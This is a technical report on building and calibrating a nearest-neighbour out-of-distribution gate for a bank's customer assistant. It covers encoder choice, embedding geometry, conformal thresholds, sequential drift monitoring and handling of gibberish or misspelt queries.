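The perfect scores in the first two rows may be largely due to length and format, since newsgroup posts are often several paragraphs long and assistant queries are usually one sentence. In the third row, both datasets consist of opinions about films, so topic can't account for much of the separation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that also suggests length matters. They scored texts by the total probability that a language model gave them, treating improbable texts as OOD. With newsgroup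 posts as ID and film-review sentences as OOD, the AUROC was 0.008, so the detector ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Total probability is the product of the probabilities of each token, so it tends to be higher for short texts. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.992, which suggests that something close to a word count could separate these two datasets almost perfectly. Sensitivity to length is a risk for a bank, because a customer who describes a card problem in four paragraphs still needs an answer.

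Later work supports the main result and qualifies the case against fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used the last token's vector from LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and scored texts by cosine distance. Without fine-tuning, every model had an AUROC of about 0.99 or more when the OOD texts came from other datasets. They also split CLINC150's banking intents in half and treated one half as OOD. On this split, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.891 and accepted 59% of OOD queries when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID queries. The largest model had an AUROC of 0.956 and accepted 20%.

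Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model to write out the name of the correct intent, instead of adding a separate classifier. On the banking split, its AUROC rose to 0.964 and it accepted 15% of OOD queries. With five examples of each intent, the AUROC on that split was 0.962. On texts from other datasets, the model's AUROC stayed above 0.99. Adding a classifier gave worse detection in their comparison. The damage that Uppaal and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on how developers fine-tune a model, and probably also on which model they use.

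For the bank, fine-tuning is most likely to help with near-OOD requests such as mortgage advice. Fine-tuning needs queries labelled by intent, though perhaps not many. The bank should check that the fine-tuned encoder still places random strings and medical questions far from in-distribution queries, since a pre-trained encoder may already do that well.

### What averaging tokens can hide

The average of a text's token embeddings can be typical of ID texts even when none of the individual embeddings are. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each embedded as a point in the plane. Every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the averages can reliably tell the two kinds of text apart.

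Averaging token vectors can also dilute a short unusual passage. Suppose a message contains a 40-token question about a card and a 5-token question about something unrelated. If the two parts didn't affect each other's vectors, the average would move only a ninth of the way from the card question towards the unrelated one. In a real model, each token's vector also reflects its context, so the effect may be weaker or stronger.

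Hofmann and colleagues' method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which some tokens count more than others. If the columns of Z are a text's token vectors and w is a learned direction, the pooled vector is

Z · softmax(β Zᵀw).

The softmax turns the tokens' scores along w into positive weights that add up to one. When β is zero, all tokens count equally and the result is the ordinary average. With a larger β, tokens that point along w count for more. In the toy case with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of an ID text score 2 and −2, so the first gets 98% of the weight and the pooled vector scores about 1.93 along w. Both tokens of an OOD text score 0, and so does their pooled vector, so the two kinds of text are now easy to separate.

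The full method learns many such directions from ID texts. For each direction, it pools all the ID tokens in the same way to get a typical value. A text's OOD score grows with its squared differences from these values. Training reduces these differences for ID texts, and a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

One test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and took its in-distribution (ID) texts from the Pile, the large, varied collection the model was trained on. The table compares AUROCs for kNN, attention pooling and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token under the model.

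| OOD texts | kNN | Perplexity | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.393 | 0.651 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.594 | 0.483 | 0.681 |
| Articles about long COVID | 0.706 | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| Clinical records | 0.756 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.815 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.653 | 0.776 | 0.867 |

On 4chan posts, kNN did worse than chance because it tended to rank them as more familiar than texts from the Pile. This may be partly because the Pile is so varied. An unusual in-distribution document can lie far from its neighbours, while an informal post can lie close to ordinary web text. A bank's reference set covers a much narrower range, so its kNN gate may not fail in the same way.

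Attention pooling has a smaller advantage at a fixed threshold. Hofmann and colleagues found that, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID texts, kNN accepted 89.6% of OOD texts on average, compared with 59.3% for perplexity and 55.8% for attention pooling. On 4chan posts, attention pooling accepted 88% and perplexity 73%, even though attention pooling had a much higher AUROC.

The clearest evidence that averaging caused part of the problem comes from Hofmann and colleagues' news summariser. With β set to zero, their method had a mean AUROC of 0.841 on the input texts and accepted 58.6% of OOD texts. With β at 0.25 and the other settings unchanged, the AUROC was 0.990 and the method accepted 4.0%. The benefit was much smaller for a translation model, where attention pooling scored 0.748 and kNN 0.710. They also chose settings such as β by testing on a separate set of outliers, so a bank with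 no OOD examples couldn't follow the same procedure. Customer queries are mostly short, so averaging is less likely to hide an odd sentence, but the bank should still include some long messages with one odd sentence when it tests an encoder.

### Crowded vectors

The embeddings of unrelated texts can point in nearly the same direction. Liu and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of CLINC150 banking queries. The average was 0.9992 for a large version of RoBERTa and 0.5529 for LLaMA-7B. For embeddings scaled to length one, these averages correspond to typical distances of about 0.04 and 0.95 between two queries, so a distance threshold that works for one of these encoders would be useless for the other.

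Small distances alone are not a problem, because kNN depends on their order and a threshold set from the bank can be lower to match. Crowding is a problem when ID and OOD texts share the cone and a large common component obscures the differences between them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in which ID texts concentrate in a cone and OOD queries deviate from it. Uppaal and colleagues' results include both cases, since their pre-trained model easily separated other datasets but did not easily separate news items from the same source.

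Liu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's weaker performance on the banking split to crowding. RoBERTa scored 0.793 there after fine-tuning, against 0.964 for LLaMA-7B. LLaMA is also a much larger and newer model, so crowding may explain only part of the gap. They overstate the result when they call LLaMA's embeddings isotropic, meaning evenly spread in all directions, because evenly spread vectors would have an average cosine near zero and LLaMA's do not.

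Centring is the simplest remedy. It subtracts the mean of the reference vectors from every vector, then scales the results to length one. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The scaling is essential because subtracting the same vector from two points doesn't change the distance between them.

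Whitening also evens out the spread of the centred vectors. It rotates them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This stops a few coordinates with very large variation from dominating the distance. In the study of program code, *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, whitening raised kNN's best AUROC from 0.710 to 0.739, and its average over all layers and model variants from 0.576 to 0.613. These gains are modest and may not carry over to customer queries. Whitening also needs plenty of data, because embeddings of 768 numbers require estimates of about 295,000 variances and covariances. With only a few hundred queries, it would mostly amplify noise.

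*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that spreading embeddings less evenly tended to improve results across three language models and nine fine-tuning tasks. Those tasks didn't involve OOD detection, but the results are a reason to test whitening, which spreads embeddings more evenly, before adopting it.

### Hubs

A hub is a stored vector that is among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of other points. Hubs arise easily in spaces with many dimensions. If μ is the mean of the stored vectors, the squared distance between a message x and a stored vector y is

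‖x − y‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + ‖y − μ‖² − 2(x − μ)·(y − μ).

For unrelated texts in many dimensions, the last term is usually small. The first term is the same for every stored vector, so the nearest vectors tend to be those closest to the mean. Suppose the message and most stored queries are at distance 1 from the mean, but one vague query, such as "I need some help", is at distance 0.6. Ignoring the last term, the message is 1.41 from a typical stored query and 1.17 from the vague one. An OOD message could pass the gate because it is close to a few vague queries, even though it resembles nothing specific that customers ask.

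There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens in text gates. Torti and colleagues found a related pattern when they removed each prompt's own benchmark. A single other benchmark then supplied, on average, 78.4% of the prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in one collection and 84.1% in the other. This shows that most of an unfamiliar prompt's nearest neighbours can come from one familiar group, but not that individual vectors act as hubs.

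The bank can look for hubs by counting how often each stored query appears as a neighbour. If it finds the 10 nearest neighbours of 1,000 calibration queries in a reference set of 10,000, each stored query will appear in one list on average. A stored query that appears in 200 lists is worth checking. It may be a common question with many true neighbours, or a vague query that the bank could remove. Centring and rescaling should also help, because they put every stored vector at the same distance from the old mean. A larger k helps too, as it does with stray entries in the reference set.

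### Comparing encoders on the bank's own queries

The bank can use published scores to choose which encoders to try, but it needs to test them on its own traffic. It could compare three or four candidates, such as a general sentence encoder, the same encoder with centring, and a version fine-tuned on the bank's intents.

1. Embed the reference and calibration sets with each encoder, and set each threshold to accept 95% of the calibration queries.
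2. Remove all the queries about one intent from the reference set and count how many of them the gate now defers. Repeat this for several intents. This gives a near-OOD test without collecting any OOD messages, as long as any fine-tuning also leaves out the removed intents.
3. Write or collect about 50 messages of each kind that the gate should defer, such as random strings, questions on other subjects, and financial questions outside the assistant's remit.
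4. Collect about 50 messages of each kind that it should accept but might not, such as slang, long complaints, spelling mistakes, and every language the bank supports.
5. Compare the deferral rates separately for each kind of message.

An average could hide the most important differences. An encoder that catches every random string and defers half of all Spanish queries might have a good average AUROC, but the bank couldn't use it. Small differences also mean little with so few messages. If a gate defers 35 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%. When two encoders are close, the bank can collect more messages of the kind they disagree on. It should also keep some messages out of the comparison, because the winner's score on the messages used to choose it will tend to be too high.

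## Setting the threshold from in-distribution data

Whichever encoder the bank chooses, it must decide how large a kNN distance is too large. The usual rule is to compute the kNN distances of, say, 1,000 ordinary customer queries, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the 950th as the threshold. About 5% of the queries lie above this value, the 95th percentile, so the gate should defer about 5% of similar queries in future. Using the 990th distance instead should reduce this to about 1%, but the gate will also let more OOD messages through.

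The choice of 95% is mostly a convention. DataEval, a library for checking machine-learning data, uses it by default in its nearest-neighbour detector, which scores inputs by their mean cosine distance to ten neighbours. PyOD, a library of anomaly detectors, flags the most unusual 10% of the training data by default. A bank that accepted the defaults could therefore defer about twice as many valid queries with PyOD as with DataEval.

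### A query that is its own neighbour

The percentile rule gives the wrong threshold if the bank searches the reference set for the neighbours of texts already in it, because each text's nearest neighbour is then itself, at a distance of zero. scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors*, a guide to part of a widely used Python library, includes an example where a search for the two nearest neighbours of each stored point returns the point itself first.

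With k = 1, all the distances are then zero, so the threshold is zero too. The gate defers every message that isn't an exact copy of a stored one, which the bank would notice at once. The error is easier to miss with a larger k. The table shows the distances for the five toy vectors with k = 3.

| Reference vector | Counting itself as a neighbour | Leaving itself out |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.347 | 0.518 |
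| 10° | 0.174 | 0.347 |
| 20° | 0.174 | 0.347 |
| 30° | 0.174 | 0.347 |
| 40° | 0.347 | 0.518 |

If the bank uses the largest of the five distances as its threshold, the correct value is 0.518, but self-matches reduce it to 0.347. The gate would then wrongly defer a message at 45 degrees, which has a kNN distance of 0.433.

When the score is the distance to the k-th neighbour, the error from a self-match usually shrinks as k grows. With k = 50, for example, the self-match only replaces the 50th neighbour with the 49th. A self-match affects the mean distance more. With k = 10, it adds a zero and removes the largest of the ten distances, which lowers the mean by at least 10%. If the encoder gives most in-distribution queries similar distances, this could put a large share of them above the threshold.

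The remedy is to exclude each text from the search for its own neighbours. scikit-learn does this automatically when the user requests neighbours for the stored points without passing them in as queries. The bank should also remove accidental copies, such as a message logged twice, because a copy also lies at distance zero. It should keep identical messages from different customers, since future customers will repeat common questions too.

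### Leave-one-out distances or a separate calibration set

Statisticians call the distances in the right-hand column leave-one-out distances. Alternatively, a bank with 10,000 queries might put 9,000 in the reference set and keep the other 1,000 as a separate calibration set. The leave-one-out method uses all 10,000 for both purposes, which helps when queries are scarce.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, compared reusing the training data for calibration with setting aside a separate calibration set, using standard anomaly-detection datasets. On the four smallest datasets, of 223 to 683 examples, a kNN detector found between 28% and 77% of the outliers with the leave-one-out method and between 1% and 38% with a separate calibration set. They did not run the leave-one-out method on four larger datasets because it required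 too much computation. On those datasets, other methods that reuse the data differed from the separate calibration set by no more than about five percentage points.

The bank would probably gain less than results on small datasets suggest. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested examples in batches and aimed to keep normal examples to at most 10% of those flagged. This requires strong evidence about each flagged example, which a small calibration set can't provide. With 100 calibration queries, the bank can learn at most that a message is more unusual than all 100, though that is enough for a single 5% threshold. The bank would also need much less computation, because most detectors need refitting for every omitted example, whereas kNN with a fixed encoder only has to ignore one stored vector.

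Leave-one-out distances are misleading if the bank fine-tuned its encoder on the reference texts. Fine-tuning tends to pull these texts closer together than new queries with the same intent. Excluding a text from the neighbour search does not undo this, because the encoder has already been trained on it. Suppose 95% of the reference texts have leave-one-out distances below 0.20, but only 85% of new ID queries do. With a threshold of 0.20, the gate would defer 15% of valid queries instead of 5%. Leaving texts out would correct this only if the bank retrained the encoder without each text in turn.

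It is much easier to keep the calibration queries out of both the reference set and the fine-tuning data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives the general condition that developers must fit the scoring rule on training data alone and keep it fixed while they score calibration and new examples. Li and colleagues used 70% of their in-distribution data to fit the detector, 10% to set the threshold and 20% to test it.

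An experiment in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* suggests that the error from reusing training data to set the threshold can be modest. The threshold was set to flag 1% of in-distribution images, using noisy simulated radar images like those used to train the networks. On 10,000 other noisy images from the same simulation, the rule flagged between 1.0% and 1.7%, depending on the network and k. Reuse may explain only part of the excess, because the new images also showed their subjects from slightly higher angles. A text encoder fine-tuned on a few thousand queries could overfit much more.

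### A threshold with a guaranteed average

With a separate calibration set, a small change to the percentile rule gives a guarantee on the average false deferral rate. The change comes from conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes as a way to quantify a model's uncertainty with no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the bank's calibration queries and a new ID query is equally likely. This holds, for example, if they are all independent random draws from the same traffic.

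Suppose there are M calibration queries, which with the new query give M + 1 distances. By exchangeability, and ignoring ties, the new distance is equally likely to have any rank among them. So the probability that it is among the largest m is m/(M + 1).

Let e be the false deferral rate that the bank will tolerate. The rule takes as its threshold the calibration distance with rank

j = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − e)⌉,

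counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The gate defers the new query only if its distance exceeds this value, which puts it among the largest M + 1 − j of all M + 1 distances. The probability of that is

(M + 1 − j)/(M + 1) ≤ e.

Ties can only make deferral less likely. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this rule for outlier detection.

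With M = 200 and e = 0.05, (M + 1)(1 − e) is 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st smallest distance. The average false deferral rate is 10/201, or just under 5%. The plain 95th percentile would use the 190th distance, giving an average of 11/201, or about 5.5%. Li and colleagues give a bound of e + 1/(M + 1), which the plain percentile also satisfies. The correction matters more for small calibration sets. With 20 calibration queries, the plain rule defers 9.5% of ID queries on average and the corrected rule 4.8%. With fewer than 19 queries for a 5% target, or fewer than 99 for a 1% target, the rank j is larger than M, and the guarantee holds only if the system lets every query through.

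The gate can make the same decision using a p-value. It counts the calibration distances at least as large as the new one, adds one, and divides the result by M + 1. It defers the message when the p-value is at most e. If 9 of 200 calibration distances are at least as large as the new one, the p-value is 10/201, or 0.0498, and the gate defers the message. The bank can also record the p-value to see how unusual each message was on a scale that does not depend on the encoder.

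The derivation does not use any property of distances, so it works for other scores too. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) scored medical questions by how many neurons they had to switch off before a language model changed its answer. They tried target false alarm rates from 0 to 50%. The measured rate stayed at or below every target for a model specialised in eye medicine, but exceeded some of the higher targets for one specialised in mental health. They attribute the excess to shortcomings in the calibration data.

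Hennhöfer and Preisach warn that leave-one-out methods have no exact guarantee in general, but for kNN with a fixed encoder, the average false deferral rate stays at or below e. If we add the new query to the reference set and measure every text's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others, the new query has the same status as the stored texts, so the argument above applies to its rank. The actual leave-one-out distances are measured without the new query, so each is the same or larger. This can only raise the threshold, which cannot increase the false deferral rate. The argument fails if the stored texts influenced the encoder.

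### How much one calibration set can be off

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but the bank has only one. If its 200 queries happen to include few unusual ones, the threshold will be too low for as long as the bank uses it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that many users can have "unlucky" calibration sets and a false-alarm rate that is consistently too high.

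For independent draws with no ties, the true false deferral rate over repeated calibration sets exactly follows a beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters M + 1 − j and j. For M = 200 and e = 0.05, the parameters are 10 and 191, which gives a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The table shows how the range narrows with more queries.

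| Calibration queries | Rank used as threshold | Standard deviation (points) | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th | 4.8 | 0.1% to 17.6% |
| 200 | 191st | 1.5 | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 951st | 0.7 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 4,751st | 0.3 | 4.4% to 5.6% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With 200 calibration queries and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets. This variation is large compared with the target because the threshold depends on the few most unusual queries in the set.

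False deferral rates also vary in practice. Using a score from a trained classifier and a 5% target, Li and colleagues measured rates of 1.1%, 1.4%, 4.0%, 4.5% and 8.6% on five collections of in-distribution texts. Chance variation in the test samples adds to the spread in such measurements.

A bank that wants more certainty can use a higher rank. With 200 calibration queries, setting the threshold at the 195th smallest distance keeps the actual false deferral rate at or below 5% for about 94% of calibration sets. The higher threshold lowers the average rate to 3%, but the gate also catches fewer OOD messages. Bates and colleagues develop a more general guarantee that holds for every threshold at once, with a probability the user chooses.

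*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tries to stabilise a nearest-neighbour threshold by resampling. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the same distances, computes the chosen percentile of each, and uses the median of those percentiles as the threshold. (Its reference set consists of harmful queries, so a small distance is the warning sign there.) This may smooth out some irregularities, but resampling the bank's 200 distances adds no new queries, so most of the variation in the table will probably remain.

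### Detection, subgroups and changing traffic

A gate can have a valid threshold and still be useless. If the gate scored messages at random, the conformal rule would still limit the false deferral rate to 5% on average, but the gate would defer only about 5% of OOD messages too. Measuring the detection rate requires testing the gate on OOD messages.

The guarantee also covers ID traffic as a whole, not each group within it. Suppose 90% of the bank's customers write in English and 10% in Spanish. If the gate defers half of the Spanish queries and none of the English ones, its overall false deferral rate is 5%. The bank can avoid this by calibrating each group separately, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends. The bank computes a threshold from each language's calibration queries and applies the one that matches the incoming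 message's language. The gate must be able to identify the group from the message, and each group needs enough calibration queries. The higher threshold for Spanish will probably also let through more Spanish OOD messages, so adding Spanish queries to the reference set may be a better first step.

When traffic changes, new queries are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. If the Spanish share in this example rises from 10% to 30%, the false deferral rate rises from 5% to 15%, even though the rate for each language stays the same. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the beta distribution may also fail to hold when the data shift or depend on one another. Messages can depend on one another even when traffic is stable. If one customer sends ten similar messages and the bank splits them at random between the reference and calibration sets, the calibration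 distances will be too small to represent new customers' messages. It is safer to assign all of a customer's messages to the same set.

Weighting can correct for some changes. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a version of the rule that weights each calibration example by how much more or less common its kind has become. In the language example, each Spanish query would count three times and each English query 0.78 times. The bank usually has to estimate the weights, which makes the guarantee only approximate. Weighting can't help with a new product that no calibration query mentions, because there are no examples of it to weight.

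### Keeping the threshold up to date

False deferrals rise when the bank launches a product, starts serving customers in another language, or attracts customers who phrase things differently. The assistant may still handle these messages well. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* tested networks trained on very noisy images. The nearest-neighbour rule flagged 48% to 92% of the clean versions as OOD, but the networks classified 91% to 99% of the clean images correctly.

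The bank can add reviewed examples of the new queries to both the reference set and the calibration set. It should then recompute the threshold, because extra stored vectors can reduce a message's kNN distance but never increase it, so the gate would gradually become more permissive with the old threshold. The new queries' share of the calibration set should be about the same as their expected share of the bank's traffic. If they make up half the calibration set but 2% of messages, the threshold will mostly reflect queries that customers rarely send.

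The bank has to recompute both the stored vectors and the threshold after any change to the encoder, including fine-tuning, centring or a change in numerical precision. A change to k or to the distance formula affects only the threshold. If an outside provider runs the encoder, the bank can check for unannounced updates by embedding a few fixed texts every day and comparing the vectors with stored copies.

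Adding deferred messages to the bank without review can cause the gate to pass messages it should catch. A larger k protects against a single stray entry but only delays this failure. If the bank stored each deferred copy of the toy message at 120 degrees, the fourth copy would pass with k = 3 and the eleventh with k = 10.

An unreviewed calibration set can also contain OOD messages. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) points out that data containing outliers are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee is lost. Suppose 8 of the 200 calibration messages are OOD and have the eight largest distances. The threshold is still the 191st smallest distance, but only one of the 192 ID queries has a larger distance. The gate would defer about 1% of ID queries instead of 5%, and more OOD messages would pass.

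Recalibrating only on messages the gate let through has the opposite effect. Their distances all lie below the current threshold, so the 95th percentile of those distances is lower still. If the reference set and the traffic stay the same, each recalibration makes the gate defer another 5% of the valid queries it had been accepting. After five recalibrations, it would defer about 26% of all valid queries. The bank should instead draw a random sample from all incoming messages, including deferred ones, and have staff remove those that are OOD.

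### A running test for changed traffic

A bank that watches its deferral rate has to decide when a rise is more than chance. If staff run an ordinary statistical test after every message, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li and colleagues' detector, SCOPE, uses a sequential test that allows for continuous checking. It tests whether deferrals persist above a baseline rate b = e + 1/(M + 1), where e is the target rate and M is the number of calibration queries. With a 5% target and 200 calibration queries, b is 0.055.

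The test also needs an alternative rate p₁, fixed in advance, to represent the kind of increase it should detect. Li and colleagues use 0.30. The evidence starts at 1. Each deferral multiplies it by p₁/b, here 5.46, and each message let through multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − b), here 0.741. The test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100. The table shows the test on an invented stream of seven messages.

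| Message | Gate's decision | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let through | 0.74 |
| 2 | Defer | 4.0 |
| 3 | Defer | 22 |
| 4 | Let through | 16 |
| 5 | Defer | 89 |
| 6 | Let through | 66 |
| 7 | Defer | 360 |

The multipliers work like a bet. If the true deferral rate is exactly b, the average multiplier is

b·(p₁/b) + (1 − b)·(1 − p₁)/(1 − b) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1,

so the bet is fair, and at any lower rate it loses money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the gambler plays. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the bank checks after every message. When Li and colleagues ran the test with a nearest-neighbour score on new texts from the same collection as the ID data, it raised an alarm in about 1% of the streams.

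With these settings the test misses moderate increases. The evidence tends to grow only when the deferral rate is above a break-even rate of about 15%. The test takes around 15 messages to raise an alarm at a deferral rate of 30%, and around 46 at 20%. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the evidence tends to shrink, and the test will probably never raise an alarm. This fits Li and colleagues' result for unsupported banking intents, where the nearest-neighbour gate deferred 9% of messages and the test raised an alarm in only 20% of the streams. Setting p₁ to 0.10 lowers the break-even rate to about 7.5%, and the test then takes around 290 messages to detect a doubling to 10%.

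Errors in the baseline matter more when the setting is more sensitive. With 200 calibration queries, a bank could by chance have a true false deferral rate of 8% from the start. With p₁ at 0.10, the evidence would slowly grow and eventually trigger an alarm although nothing had changed. Bates and colleagues prove that sharing a calibration set causes a similar problem for a standard test that combines p-values from many messages. In large samples with three new messages per calibration query, the test's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. For the sequential test, using a larger calibration set or setting the baseline at the top of its plausible range reduces the problem.

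The baseline also has to allow for the OOD messages the bank normally receives. In the invented example of 1,000 labelled messages, the gate deferred 5% of ID messages but 11.5% of all messages. The overall deferral rate would therefore exceed a baseline of 5.5% from the first day, before anything had changed. To detect a change, the bank should first measure its usual deferral rate over several weeks and set the baseline slightly above it.

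A long quiet period can delay the alarm. After 1,000 messages at a 5% deferral rate, the evidence in the original test is typically so close to zero that detecting a jump to 30% would take nearly 700 messages instead of 15. The bank can restart the test every week, but each restart brings a new 1% chance of a false alarm, or about one false alarm every two years at most. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes a version that handles restarts within a single test and keeps the overall limit on false alarms, if the p-values meet its assumptions.

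Their software also uses the p-values instead of the gate's yes-or-no decisions. In one setting, each message multiplies the evidence by 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01, 1 for 0.25 and 0.5 for 1. This can show messages moving away from the reference set before many of them cross the threshold.

An alarm shows that deferrals have become more common, but staff have to read some of the deferred messages to find out why. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the nearest-neighbour version raised an alarm in every stream of reworded but supported banking queries. If a bank found that its deferred messages were also reworded supported queries, it should add reviewed examples to its reference and calibration sets and recompute the threshold. If it found a wave of attacks instead, it should leave those messages out of both sets.

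## Gibberish and off-domain queries

Calibration on ID queries fixes how many of them the gate defers, but how many OOD messages it catches depends on where the encoder places those messages. Random characters may not be easy to catch, even though a string such as "xq7 vbn rrk" has no meaning that could resemble a banking question. An encoder returns a vector for any string, and its developers usually train it only to arrange real texts by meaning, so nothing in that training requires it to place nonsense far from real texts.

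### Random characters

In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) tested random strings with encoders built for document search. One test used 256 scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 documents. With the encoder E5, the average cosine similarity to a claim was 0.838 for its best relevant document and 0.742 for a random string. For vectors of length one, these correspond to Euclidean distances of about 0.57 and 0.72. The random string ranked above the best relevant document for only 0.4% of the claims, but its average rank was 1,481, which is closer to the claim than about 70% of the real documents.

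The gap between gibberish and relevant documents varies with the encoder. With E5, a string of repeated colons scored 0.737, about 0.10 below the best relevant document. With BGE, it scored 0.571, about 0.23 below, but still ranked ahead of about 40% of the documents on average.

These figures show that the embedding of a nonsense string can fall among those of ordinary text, but they don't give a detection rate for a gate, which compares a message with the nearest of thousands of stored queries. Whether a gate catches such a string depends on how close together the ID queries are. With the E5 distances above, a threshold of 0.65 would separate the random string from a good match. A bank whose customers ask about many different things might need a threshold of 0.75 to accept 95% of their queries, and the random string would also pass.

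Deliberately constructed nonsense is harder to catch. Gupta used an automated search to raise the similarity scores of unreadable strings, and the resulting strings often ranked above every real document. Strings made for one encoder mostly failed on others, and no customer will type one by accident. The strings contained almost no dictionary words, so the bank could catch them with a simple check on the share of recognisable words, provided it has a word list for every language it serves.

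An encoder's vectors can contain enough information to identify gibberish even when distance alone does not reveal it. *Signal in Noise* (2022) examined CharacterBERT, a language model that builds its word vectors from individual characters. A classifier trained on these vectors distinguished random letter strings from common English words with 98.9% accuracy. It was trained on examples of both, whereas a gate built only from ID queries has no examples of gibberish. The classifier also labelled 64% of 20,000 invented, English-like words as real. A message full of plausible but meaningless product names may therefore be harder to detect than random keystrokes.

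### Shuffled, misspelt and very short messages

An encoder that averages one fixed vector per word cannot detect shuffled words, because "activate my new card" and "card new my activate" have the same embedding and the distance between them is zero. Modern encoders take word order into account, but it may not change the embedding much. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) found that scrambling text has little effect on language models' predictions when the order adds little information. Their classification of film reviews as positive or negative almost never changed. When scrambling destroyed more of the information, their answers on a test of whether one sentence follows from another matched the original answers little more often than chance. The study measured predictions rather than embedding distances, so it is only indirect evidence about a distance-based gate.

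A bank can usually accept shuffled queries such as "Card new activate how", because they resemble what people type into a search box and the standard reply is appropriate. The risk comes from queries that use the same words to ask different things, such as "Can I pay my credit card from my savings account?" and "Can I pay my savings account from my credit card?" A detector that accepts one will probably accept the other.

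Spelling errors can shift a message's embedding more than missing words do. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how well nine sentence encoders' similarity scores matched human judgements before and after corrupting the text. The encoders kept 87% to 89% of their original performance when 10% of the words were removed, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced at random.

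Part of the reason is that changing a given percentage of characters damages more words than changing the same percentage of words. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one error. Tokenisation adds to the damage, because a tokeniser may store "activate" as a single token but has to split "actixate" into several unrelated pieces. Tao and colleagues found that changing one character altered about three tokens on average, while removing a word altered between one and two.

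A gate could therefore defer a badly typed question about a lost card while letting a shuffled one through. Most customers make fewer errors than this, but someone typing in a hurry on a phone may come close. Tao and colleagues recommend correcting spelling before computing embeddings. The bank would have to apply the same correction to its reference and calibration sets. Training on misspelt copies also helps a little. In one test, an encoder kept 59% of its performance at 10% character noise after this training, up from 52% without it. A model that reads single characters kept 70%, compared with 49% to 55% for three ordinary models trained in the same way.

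Very short messages are a separate problem, which these experiments barely tested because they mostly used whole sentences. "Card" gives an encoder little information, and its nearest neighbours may be whichever stored queries are vaguest. "Yes" can't be judged by itself, because it is a good reply to "Have you lost your card?" but useless as an opening message. The bank could embed the last few turns of the conversation together, if it builds the reference and calibration sets in the same way. It could also skip the gate for one-word openings and ask the customer for more detail.

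### How perplexity differs from distance

For a text of T tokens, perplexity (the measure of improbability in the AP-OOD tests) is

exp[ −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ],

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives each token 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000.

Perplexity depends on how predictably the words follow one another, while kNN distance depends on whether the whole message resembles something in the reference set. The table's entries are predictions based on these definitions, not measurements.

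| Message | Perplexity | kNN distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Very high | Often large, but varies with the encoder |
| One character repeated 200 times | Low, once the pattern is clear | Varies with the encoder |
| Shuffled question about a card | High | Often small |
| Card question with many spelling errors | High | Moderate to large |
| Well-written question about a drug | Low | Large |
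| Well-written request for mortgage advice | Low | Small to moderate |

Perplexity suits gibberish better, while nearest-neighbour distance is better suited to detecting a change of subject. Neither helps much in detecting the mortgage request. Perplexity is also erratic for very short messages, because it is averaged over only one or two tokens and the model has no earlier text from which to predict the first.

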